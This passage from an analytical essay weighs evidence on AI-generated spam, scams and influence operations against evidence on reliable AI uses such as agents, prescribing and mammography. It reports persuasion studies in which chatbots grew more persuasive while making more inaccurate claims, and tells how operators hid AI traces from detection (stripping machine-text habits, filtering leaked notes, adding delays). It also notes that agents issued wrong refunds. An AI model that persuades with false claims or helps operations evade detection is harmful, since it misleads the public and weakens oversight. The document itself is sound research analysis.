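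The researchers ran three AI-text detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda, which took part in the study, had caught in its customers' mail. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) gives the period as February 2022 to April 2025, which includes nine months of mail from before ChatGPT. The researchers also tested the detectors on emails they had generated with LLMs, to see how much AI text each detector missed.

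All three detectors showed a steady rise in LLM-generated messages after ChatGPT's launch. Based on the most precise detector, LLMs had generated at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages by April 2025. Greenberg reports in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* that the share of spam rose continually until early 2024, jumped that March, and then fluctuated.

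The difference between 51% and 14% is what we would expect if the threshold claim were true, because a failed message matters much less in bulk spam than in an attack on a single company. But the difference could have other causes. A fraudulent request for payment may be only two or three sentences long, so an LLM saves the writer little time. A short email also gives a detector less text to analyze, so the 14% may be further below the true share than the 51% is.

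Attackers used the models in fairly modest ways. Hao and colleagues found evidence that attackers polished their emails and produced multiple versions of the same message. Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, compares producing multiple versions to marketers' A/B tests of wording. Storm's operators were already varying their spam automatically in 2008. Polishing removes errors, so it is not evidence that spam works despite them. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, told Shein that AI's 51% share of spam was nothing to worry about as long as AI-generated spam remained text-based.

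The AI share also doesn't measure the volume of spam. If a spammer who used to send a million human-written emails now sends a million AI-written ones, the share rises from zero to 100% but the amount of spam stays the same. The study can't test the growth claim either, because it did not measure how much honest email people now write with AI. If marketers had also adopted AI for half of their email, spammers would not be ahead of them. The sample includes only emails that Barracuda caught, so the real share is higher than 51% if AI-written spam gets past filters more often than human-written spam, and lower if it gets past them less often.

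Only 135 of the 24,768 business email compromise complaints to the FBI in 2025 (0.5%) carried the AI tag, while the study's detector found AI text in 14% of such emails. The detector checked emails that a filter had caught, not frauds that led to a complaint, but the gap is large enough to suggest that complaints miss most AI writing in this kind of fraud.

### What criminals have and haven't changed

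The FBI describes AI mainly as an aid to existing schemes. Investment scammers use it to produce fake celebrity endorsements and thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. Romance scammers use it for profiles and scripts. Criminals also clone the voice of a relative who is supposedly in trouble. Victims attributed just over $5 million of losses to this scheme in 2025, or about 0.02% of the total. The true share is higher if some families never realise the voice was cloned.

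Errors matter more in another scheme the FBI describes. Impostors apply for remote jobs, apparently to get into companies' computer networks, and disguise their voices in video interviews. Interviewers have noticed that the sound doesn't match the applicant's lips, or that a cough on screen doesn't match what they hear. An impostor who applies for many jobs can fail some interviews and still get hired elsewhere, but each visible fault can lose him that job and warn the employer.

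Criminals have been slower to adopt the personalised emails that did well in Heiding and colleagues' experiment. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing (2026)* examined 6,000 phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects reports of them. A set of LLM judges classified 3,937 as spear phishing but found personalised content in only 8.6%. When three models wrote emails for the same study using details from targets' social media, 75% to 92% were personalised. In a check of 200 emails, the judges and human reviewers agreed 99% of the time on which were spear phishing, so that classification is probably sound.

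The 8.6% may understate recent use, because the collection includes emails from before 2023 and people may not report the most convincing emails. Even so, a tenfold difference suggests that many attackers had not adopted a cheap, available method, possibly because generic messages already bring in as many victims as they can handle.

Scams by text message have changed more. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 175,430 scam conversations from screenshots that people posted to four Reddit communities between June 2020 and December 2025. They divided the conversations into click-based scams, which send a link straight away, and reply-based scams, which start a conversation. Reply-based scams grew 100% a year and click-based scams grew 57%. Romance scams grew fastest, from 275 posts in 2020 to more than 39,000 in 2025.

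Chatbots reduce the work of holding a conversation, which should favour reply-based scams, so the growth is in the expected direction. Its size is much less certain. The data for 2020 cover only seven months, so the starting point is too low, and scaling it up to a full year would cut the growth rates to about 80% and 41%. More than half of the conversations date from 2025, and Lu and Butler warn that people may have been posting more as well as receiving more. Reply-based scams were also growing before ChatGPT existed. Until 2024, the most common type was the "wrong number" text, a friendly message that seems to have reached the recipient by accident.

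Lu and Butler found that many scams follow rigid templates, though none of their research questions concerns whether a person or a model wrote the messages. Opening messages would presumably vary more if an LLM wrote each one afresh, but scammers could still paste the same opening line and use a model only for the replies.

Reuse is common elsewhere too. Ma and colleagues analysed 102,054 reports that people made to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, between February 2024 and October 2025. By matching details such as phone numbers, domains and email addresses, they linked over 30% of the incidents to distinct campaigns. The largest campaign had 3,809 incidents and used all 18 of the storylines they identified. Scammers who find a story that works can reuse it with small changes, so the cost of writing matters as little to them as it did to the pharmacy spammers.

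### How growth percentages mislead

Companies that sell fraud protection often publish much more dramatic numbers. *AI-Generated Phishing Emails* (Leo, 2026), an article for the scam-checking service ScamVerify, describes a "14x surge" because the AI-written share of reported phishing rose from 4% to 56% in three years. A share can grow this much without any increase in total phishing. If people reported 1,000 phishing emails in both the first and last year, the number written by AI would have risen from 40 to 560 while the number written by people fell from 960 to 440.

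The multiple also depends heavily on the accuracy of the first measurement. Suppose the detector catches all AI text but also wrongly flags 3% of human-written emails. The true AI share would then have started at about 1% and ended at about 55%, so the same data would give an increase of more than 50 times. Hao and colleagues' check against emails from before ChatGPT guards against this problem. If a company reports only the multiple, readers can't tell whether it made a similar check.

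Definitions of a victim vary too. *AI-powered scams drove surge in fraud attempts during 2025* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that a survey by the security company F-Secure counted 40 million American victims, compared with Gallup's 15.1 million. But only 52% of the victims in F-Secure's survey had lost money. If that percentage applies to the 40 million, about 21 million lost money, which is much closer to Gallup's figure. F-Secure also found that the number of people losing money had more than doubled in a year, while fraud reports to the FTC rose by about 15%.

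Some estimates that look independent reuse the FBI's data. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group took the losses in complaints to the FBI and scaled them up to account for unreported losses. Both the total and the AI figure are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI share is still 4.3%. Using the same multiplier for every category assumes that victims report AI-related fraud, and mention the AI, as often as victims of other fraud report theirs.

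## Evidence from influence operations

Influence operations usually leave no record of their effects, unlike fraud, where a victim has lost money. Someone who reads a false story about a politician and votes differently six months later doesn't report it, and the operator never finds out. Operators know what they spend but not what they gain, so they can't calculate how accurate the content must be to break even.

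Some operators have paying clients, so they don't need to change anyone's mind. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of the company's Claude models, describes an Istanbul technology company that sold an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. The platform ran about a thousand fake accounts and let the user set the number of artificial views for each target. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. For a firm like this, *B* in the break-even formula is the client's fee, and the firm can tolerate any error that the client doesn't notice.

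Propaganda doesn't have to be true to work, as Marcus pointed out early on, but it does need people's attention. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes what it took to get that attention in 2016. At its height, a team of 400 at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week about American politics, or about 2.5 per person. An LLM could write that much in an afternoon. But the agency also had 470 pages, accounts and groups, which it used to reach an estimated 126 million Facebook users. Researchers still disagree about what effect the campaign had.

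### Persuasive models make more false claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and around 40% of the effect remained a month later.

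The models persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Giving them information about the listener added less than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would persuade best. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an older GPT-4o. A propagandist banned by the large AI companies could therefore still run a persuasive model on his own computer.

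The researchers then used another LLM to check 466,769 of the claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the more persuasive set-ups were usually less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o had instructions to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Other changes had these effects, in percentage points:

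| Change to the model | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer training of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply likeliest to persuade (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling an open model to make things up | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

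GPT-4o was at its most persuasive when it got 38% of its facts wrong, an error rate that would make a refund bot useless to a shop. This is good evidence that political persuasion can work despite factual errors, so Marcus was right that hallucinations "are not an obstacle" to propagandists. But these experiments don't support his view that they are "a virtue". Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, and false claims had no advantage over true ones once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

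Propagandists have an advantage in using AI to persuade because they don't need to check its claims. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is about three times as many true claims per conversation (15.5 instead of 4.7) and seven times as many false ones (6.6 instead of 0.9). An honest campaign that had to verify all 22 claims would need a fact-checker for every conversation, or a slower and less persuasive bot.

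### Contests with human experts

Many of the same researchers later compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and researched them in advance (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The gap between AI and coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and writing speed. Without that limit, the AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54.

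Speakers in these chats lost little by being wrong. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt the speaker had lied.

However, these effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An operator who wants to influence an election would have to reach people shortly before the vote or keep talking to them.

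An influence operator may also want people to act, which is a different task from changing their attitudes. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were no better at getting signatures. Of eight strategies, the one that relied on facts about the issue did worst, though it still added 16.2 points. The gains came mostly from people who already supported the cause. The link between persuasion and inaccuracy may therefore matter less to an operator trying to mobilise sympathisers.

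### When nobody pays people to listen

All of these participants had agreed to a paid conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

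The single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the eight-week stealth campaign. The researchers estimate that in a vote on the question, the conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the stealth campaign by one, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The main difficulty was that the chatbot rarely found an opening to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. Rarity explains only part of the result, because even among people whom the chatbot reached with its argument, the estimated effect of these passing mentions was only about a fifth of that of the single conversation, which made a long argument full of claims.

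Users in the stealth group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that secretly steers its own chatbot therefore risks losing customers.

This test is limited evidence about influence operations. Participants knew they were in a study, and Velez and colleagues kept the chatbot's arguments restrained. Most covert campaigns also don't control a chatbot that people already use. They have to get strangers to notice a post or reply to a fake account, which may be harder still.

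### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines what AI did for a working propagandist, which experiments can't show. It studies the rare case of DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that switched to AI while it was running. The site posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied articles from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, replacing the original outlet's name with its own. From 20 September, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News, Russian state media and others with the slant its operators wanted.

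Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site switched to AI, its daily output was 2.4 times what it had been in its more active period before the switch. They excluded the two months just before the switch, when output had dropped, because including them would have exaggerated the increase. The operation may also have changed in other ways at the same time.

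The site also covered a wider range of subjects, according to the study. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article was about each of 28 topics, and then calculated the article's entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the article about topic *i*. An article about a single topic scores zero. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45 after the switch. But this average measures how mixed each article is, not how varied the site is. A site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score zero. The better evidence of breadth is that the site began to draw on mainstream and Russian-language outlets, which it could not have used by copying and pasting without losing its slant.

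In a survey, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the author's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The older articles were copied from other outlets, so the AI was roughly as persuasive as partisan writers whom the operators had never had to pay.

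That makes DC Weekly an odd test of whether AI removes a labour shortage, because copying and pasting already took very little labour. The study also measured output and persuasiveness, not readership. The thousands of routine articles probably served mainly to make the site look real. The articles that spread were more than a dozen carefully crafted false stories. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one that claimed Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

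### How many real people the campaigns reached

AI companies can see what operators ask their models to write, and some then look for the results online. They often rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Category One campaigns use one platform and Category Two campaigns use several, but neither kind spreads to real communities. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns that probably originated in China, and Anthropic's report covers several others.

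| Campaign | What it used AI to produce | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Two campaigns about American data centres, technology and tariffs | Short comments, images and cartoons | Category One; most posts got little or no engagement |
| Network run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites | Category Two; little engagement with most articles |
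| Malaysian election platform | Software for running fake accounts, rewritten news, false dossiers | Category Two |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | Category Four; daily broadcasts on an FM station |

The French agency's network published about 127 articles per site and had more than 250 accounts to comment on them, yet Anthropic found no sign that its content spread beyond its own accounts. The Russian operation reached the public because it already had a radio station. Anthropic also found that campaigns that worked through state media had the widest real reach. A former editor at a Russian outlet used Claude to write a post that got about 2,000 views on Telegram, while another user's text was broadcast on Russian television or radio.

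These reports probably understate what AI can do for a campaign. Anthropic says it sometimes stops operations before they can build an audience. Both companies see only operators who use their models, and OpenAI reports that China's "cyber special operations" favour open models run on the operators' own machines. The most careful operators may therefore be missing from the sample. OpenAI was a target of one of the campaigns it describes and has a commercial interest in data centres, but neither fact gives it much reason to play down the campaigns' reach.

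The format of the campaigns may partly explain their poor results. In the experiments, AI was most persuasive in long conversations, but the Chinese campaigns mostly used it to write short comments. In the contest with debaters, limiting the AI to about 50 words per message reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points.

### Mistakes that expose a network

A propagandist can lose a whole network through a mistake that reveals how he works. Some DC Weekly articles appeared with the model's notes still attached. One note was that the article "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". These notes helped Wack and colleagues identify the model, the date of the switch and the operators' aims. The French agency's sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic took this as a sign of coordination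 and traced the sites to a single operator through their shared hosting.

The risk of a revealing mistake grows with the number of articles, as it does for a scammer who holds more conversations. If each article has a probability *e* of containing such a mistake, the probability of at least one in *n* articles is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one revealing mistake in the network's 8,913 articles is 59%. To keep that chance below 5%, the operator would need *e* to be below about one in 170,000.

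An operator can easily catch these mistakes. A text search for phrases like "please note" would have found many of DC Weekly's leaks, and a random delay would have hidden the three-minute coincidence. Exposure also doesn't always set an operation back much. After the BBC and researchers at Clemson University identified DC Weekly in December 2023, its operators quickly created several similar sites.

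An operator with a real following has much more to lose from exposure than one with no audience, who can buy new web addresses and accounts and start again. This may be why the Russian operator in the Central African Republic told Claude to remove the formatting habits that make text look machine-written. If so, propagandists become less tolerant of errors as they become more successful.

### Is labour or attention in short supply?

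Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that groups of cooperating AI agents could imitate human social behaviour and influence whole populations. Marcus co-wrote the paper, a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2026. If they are right, the Internet Research Agency was limited by its staff of 400, and software can remove that limit. An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI has cut the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence services.

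In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) consider such fears overblown. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, they argue that better AI does little to improve the systems for targeting messages, and that most recipients don't pay attention to the messages anyway. More polished text might backfire if it makes a post look less authentic. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that AI did not have the large effects people had predicted for the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. This gives their view some support, but models have become much more capable since those elections.

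The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's total effect depends on how many people see it as well as how well it persuades each of them. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot that persuades 10% of the 1,000 people who talk to it changes 100 minds, while a television story that persuades 0.5% of its 100,000 viewers changes 500.

The campaigns in the companies' reports fit the attention view better, but they don't refute Schroeder and colleagues. Most of those campaigns used AI to write articles and comments or to manage accounts, whereas a swarm would need fake people who build relationships and adapt to replies. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms (2026)*, a paper on Africa, calls such swarms plausible in the near future and suggests that models' weaknesses in some languages may prevent the swarms from running without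 human help. Swarms might also create their own audience if hundreds of fake accounts praising a post led a platform to show it to real users. The French agency's 250 commenting accounts don't seem to have done this.

Readership figures from before and after an operator adopts AI would help settle the dispute. If a shortage of labour was limiting readership, a site like DC Weekly that publishes 2.4 times as many articles should gain many more readers in total. The same number of readers would be spread over more articles if the limit was their attention. It would also help to know whether new operations without a radio station or an established following start to win real audiences, and whether strangers keep talking to AI personas when nobody pays them to.

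Reports from AI companies aren't enough to answer these questions, because they leave out campaigns that succeeded undetected. A social media platform could get better evidence by drawing a random sample of political accounts with many real followers and investigating who runs them. If AI personas made up a noticeable share of that sample, it would be strong evidence against the attention view, however many failed campaigns the companies had caught.

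## Evidence on uses that need reliable AI

If unreliable AI helps deceivers first, we would expect people who need correct answers to still be waiting for AI they can rely on. They could be waiting because models become reliable more slowly than they become capable, or because it takes a long time to prove that a reliable model is safe to use.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025. The models worked as *agents*, carrying out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. The tests used two sets of tasks. GAIA, with 165 tasks, covered general research and file handling. τ-bench simulated an airline's customer service desk, where the agent could issue refunds and change bookings. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because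 other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. It then tried again with reworded instructions, with tools that failed a fifth of the time, and with data in unfamiliar formats. These runs produced twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | How newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of steps, put them in the same order, and cost about the same | Little better; small models were often as consistent as large ones |
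| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faulty tools, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models, old and new, coped with faults and formats; many still stumbled over rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for right answers than wrong ones, and a score that combines the two | Confidence matched success better; it separated right from wrong better on τ-bench but mostly worse on GAIA |
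| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that does | Far fewer violations, and few severe ones |

Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases, but the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency, the score based on (2*p* − 1)², ranged from 30% to 75%. If *C* is that score, two runs of the same task end the same way with probability (1 + *C*)/2, or roughly 65% to 88% of the time, while two coin tosses match 50% of the time. Even at the top of the range, an agent that handled the same request twice would succeed once and fail once about one time in eight.

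Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, which is a bad sign for the shop with the refund bot. But agents' confidence on τ-bench generally became better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. If the bot's confidence does this, a clerk can check only the doubtful cases.

The overall score also leaves out safety, which had improved markedly in newer models. Rabanser and colleagues had a good reason to exclude it, since an average can hide a rare disaster. But a business deciding whether to use an agent cares about how serious its errors are as well as how many it makes, so the overall score understates how much more usable the agents became.

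Rabanser and colleagues list several other limits. They used only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, and relied on an LLM to judge safety. They also turned off the main source of randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now about a year old.

They also answer the objection that models will become reliable anyway as they improve. They agree that a model that is always right is always consistent, but say that current models are far from that point and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models get better. This reply is stronger for tests than for businesses, because work such as handling refund requests doesn't get harder each year as models improve. A business with a fixed task can wait until models almost never fail at it.

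### How long the wait is

Data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, help to estimate how long it will take AI to become reliable enough for these uses. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports very similar trends for the two, and METR expects similar trends at higher success rates. It does not publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

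GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The 50% horizon was about 5.5 times as long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in their November 2026 update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If both horizons grow at that rate, models reach 80% success on a given task about two and a half doublings, or nine months, after they reach 50%.

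METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results, and extending GPT-5's curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. That is roughly eight doublings below its 50% horizon, or nearly two and a half years of progress. This extrapolates well beyond the data, so it is only a rough guide. By this estimate, a scammer who can use a model that succeeds half the time gets a head start of a few years on any particular task over a shop that needs 99%.

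Parallel trends imply that the head start stays the same length. It would grow if reliability were improving more slowly than capability, as Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest. METR's later measurements provide weak evidence of this. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The longest 80% horizon at around that time was an hour and ten minutes, so the ratio between the two horizons had risen from 5.5 to about 10. However, Cotra, who works at METR, warns that the 50% horizon could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had too few long tasks. At 5.3 hours, the ratio would have fallen to 4.5, meaning the gap had narrowed.

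The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

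An 80% success rate could mean that a model succeeds on 80% of its attempts at each task, or that it always succeeds at 80% of tasks and always fails at the rest. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A business that could identify in advance the tasks the model always fails could give them to people instead of waiting for a better model.

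### Work without a clear right answer

A computer can mark the answers to METR's original tasks, so developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. This is much harder when success is a matter of opinion or takes months to confirm. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the recent speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

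The November update included some tasks of this kind. Models designed tests of AI that METR's researchers might use, and the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. There were too few such tasks to tell how fast models are improving.

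Ordinary office work seems to fall somewhere between the two. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including two of the strongest available, real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of several-hour research tasks without help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks in the software that runs the company's models.

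Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Naam's benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of the gap is expected, since METR says its tasks are cleaner than real work, which depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If, hypothetically, 15% were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would look very short even if it handled ordinary tasks well. Still, a factor of 33 is large, and a manager who relied on the benchmark would probably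 hand over far too much unsupervised work.

OpenAI's researchers still use these agents all day. *Research acceleration* (2026) describes them running several sessions at once, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. An agent that fails half the time is worth using if the person who gave it the task will notice the failures. It is much harder to use where nobody can notice them, or where a patient is the one who does.

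### Prescribing acne cream in Utah

In October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health began to issue first prescriptions for acne in Utah, without an office visit. Regulators allowed this as a one-year pilot with three stages, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes:

- for the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it reaches the patient;
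- in the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily;
- after that, a doctor reviews a sample of its prescriptions each week.

A spammer can go from a hundred messages to a hundred million in an afternoon, and nobody has to approve the first hundred.

Even these stages provide only limited evidence of safety. If a system treats *n* patients without a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). That upper limit is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. To show that fewer than one prescription in 10,000 does serious harm, the company would need about 30,000 patients with no failures. Where errors are rare but terrible, deployment therefore has to wait for evidence even if the AI is already good enough.

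Doctors' time also limits how fast the service can grow. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). If a review took a doctor two minutes at $150 an hour (both invented figures), it would cost $5, slightly more than the patient pays that month. The company can afford to have doctors review every prescription for a hundred patients, but probably not for a hundred thousand.

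Nolla made the problem easier by choosing work in which mistakes do little harm. Its AI selects from a list of approved treatments, offers only creams and other topical products, and does not handle severe acne. The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. Suppose every disagreement were an error and a correct prescription were worth $5, as in the refund task. A system that is right 96% of the time would be worth using unchecked as long as the average error cost less than about $119. Errors in prescribing acne cream might well cost less than that, unlike errors in prescribing chemotherapy.

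The pilot is imperfect evidence that unreliability causes delay, because even an AI that never made a mistake would face legal limits on who may prescribe drugs and questions about federal approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

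### When checking is cheap

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than any referee could read, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

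A finished proof must have no errors, but a mathematician can tolerate almost any number of failed attempts at it. If an attempt costs *c* to make and *v* to check, and succeeds with probability *p*, a correct proof costs (*c* + *v*)/*p* on average. If each attempt costs $10 to make and check, and one in a thousand succeeds, a correct proof costs $10,000 on average, which would be a bargain for a famous theorem. The same calculation applies to spam, except that in mathematics a computer discards the failures before they bother anyone. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but that takes much less work than reading the proof. More attempts won't help with a problem that the model can't solve at all, like the third of METR's tasks at which GPT-5 always failed.

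A programmer can run AI-written code against a set of tests in seconds, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that human review is why coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes. But tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. METR found that agents' results are much lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Tests therefore reduce the work of checking, but an experienced programmer may still need to read the code that passes.

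In medicine, AI's output can rarely be checked instantly, but people and AI can share the work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other, AI scored the images for risk so that one radiologist could read most of them and two could read the riskiest. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under the usual procedure, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the work of reading images by 44%, according to a 2026 ecancer report on the trial.

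The benefit to patients is less certain than those figures suggest. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Together with the detection rates, it implies that radiologists using AI found about 29% more cancers at screening. Most of the extra cancers would not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

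Even so, AI saved labour in a high-stakes use without replacing human judgement. A radiologist still looked at the images, and the AI helped decide which ones needed a second opinion. Doctorow listed reading X-rays among the uses where the cost of checking could cancel out the savings. That didn't happen in this trial because the usual procedure already included two people, and the AI made one of them unnecessary for most patients.

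### Comparing the growth of use and misuse

Lawful use of chatbots has grown greatly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the total at 1.2 billion in September 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of users grew about eightfold, while fraud losses reported to the FBI rose by about two thirds.

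The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that honest use is growing far faster than misuse. Fraud was already a large business before chatbots existed, and an eightfold rise in its total over two years would be a catastrophe. ChatGPT started with no users in late 2022, and a new product can multiply its users very quickly. It would make more sense to compare ChatGPT's growth with the growth of AI-assisted fraud, but the FBI has published only one year of data on that.

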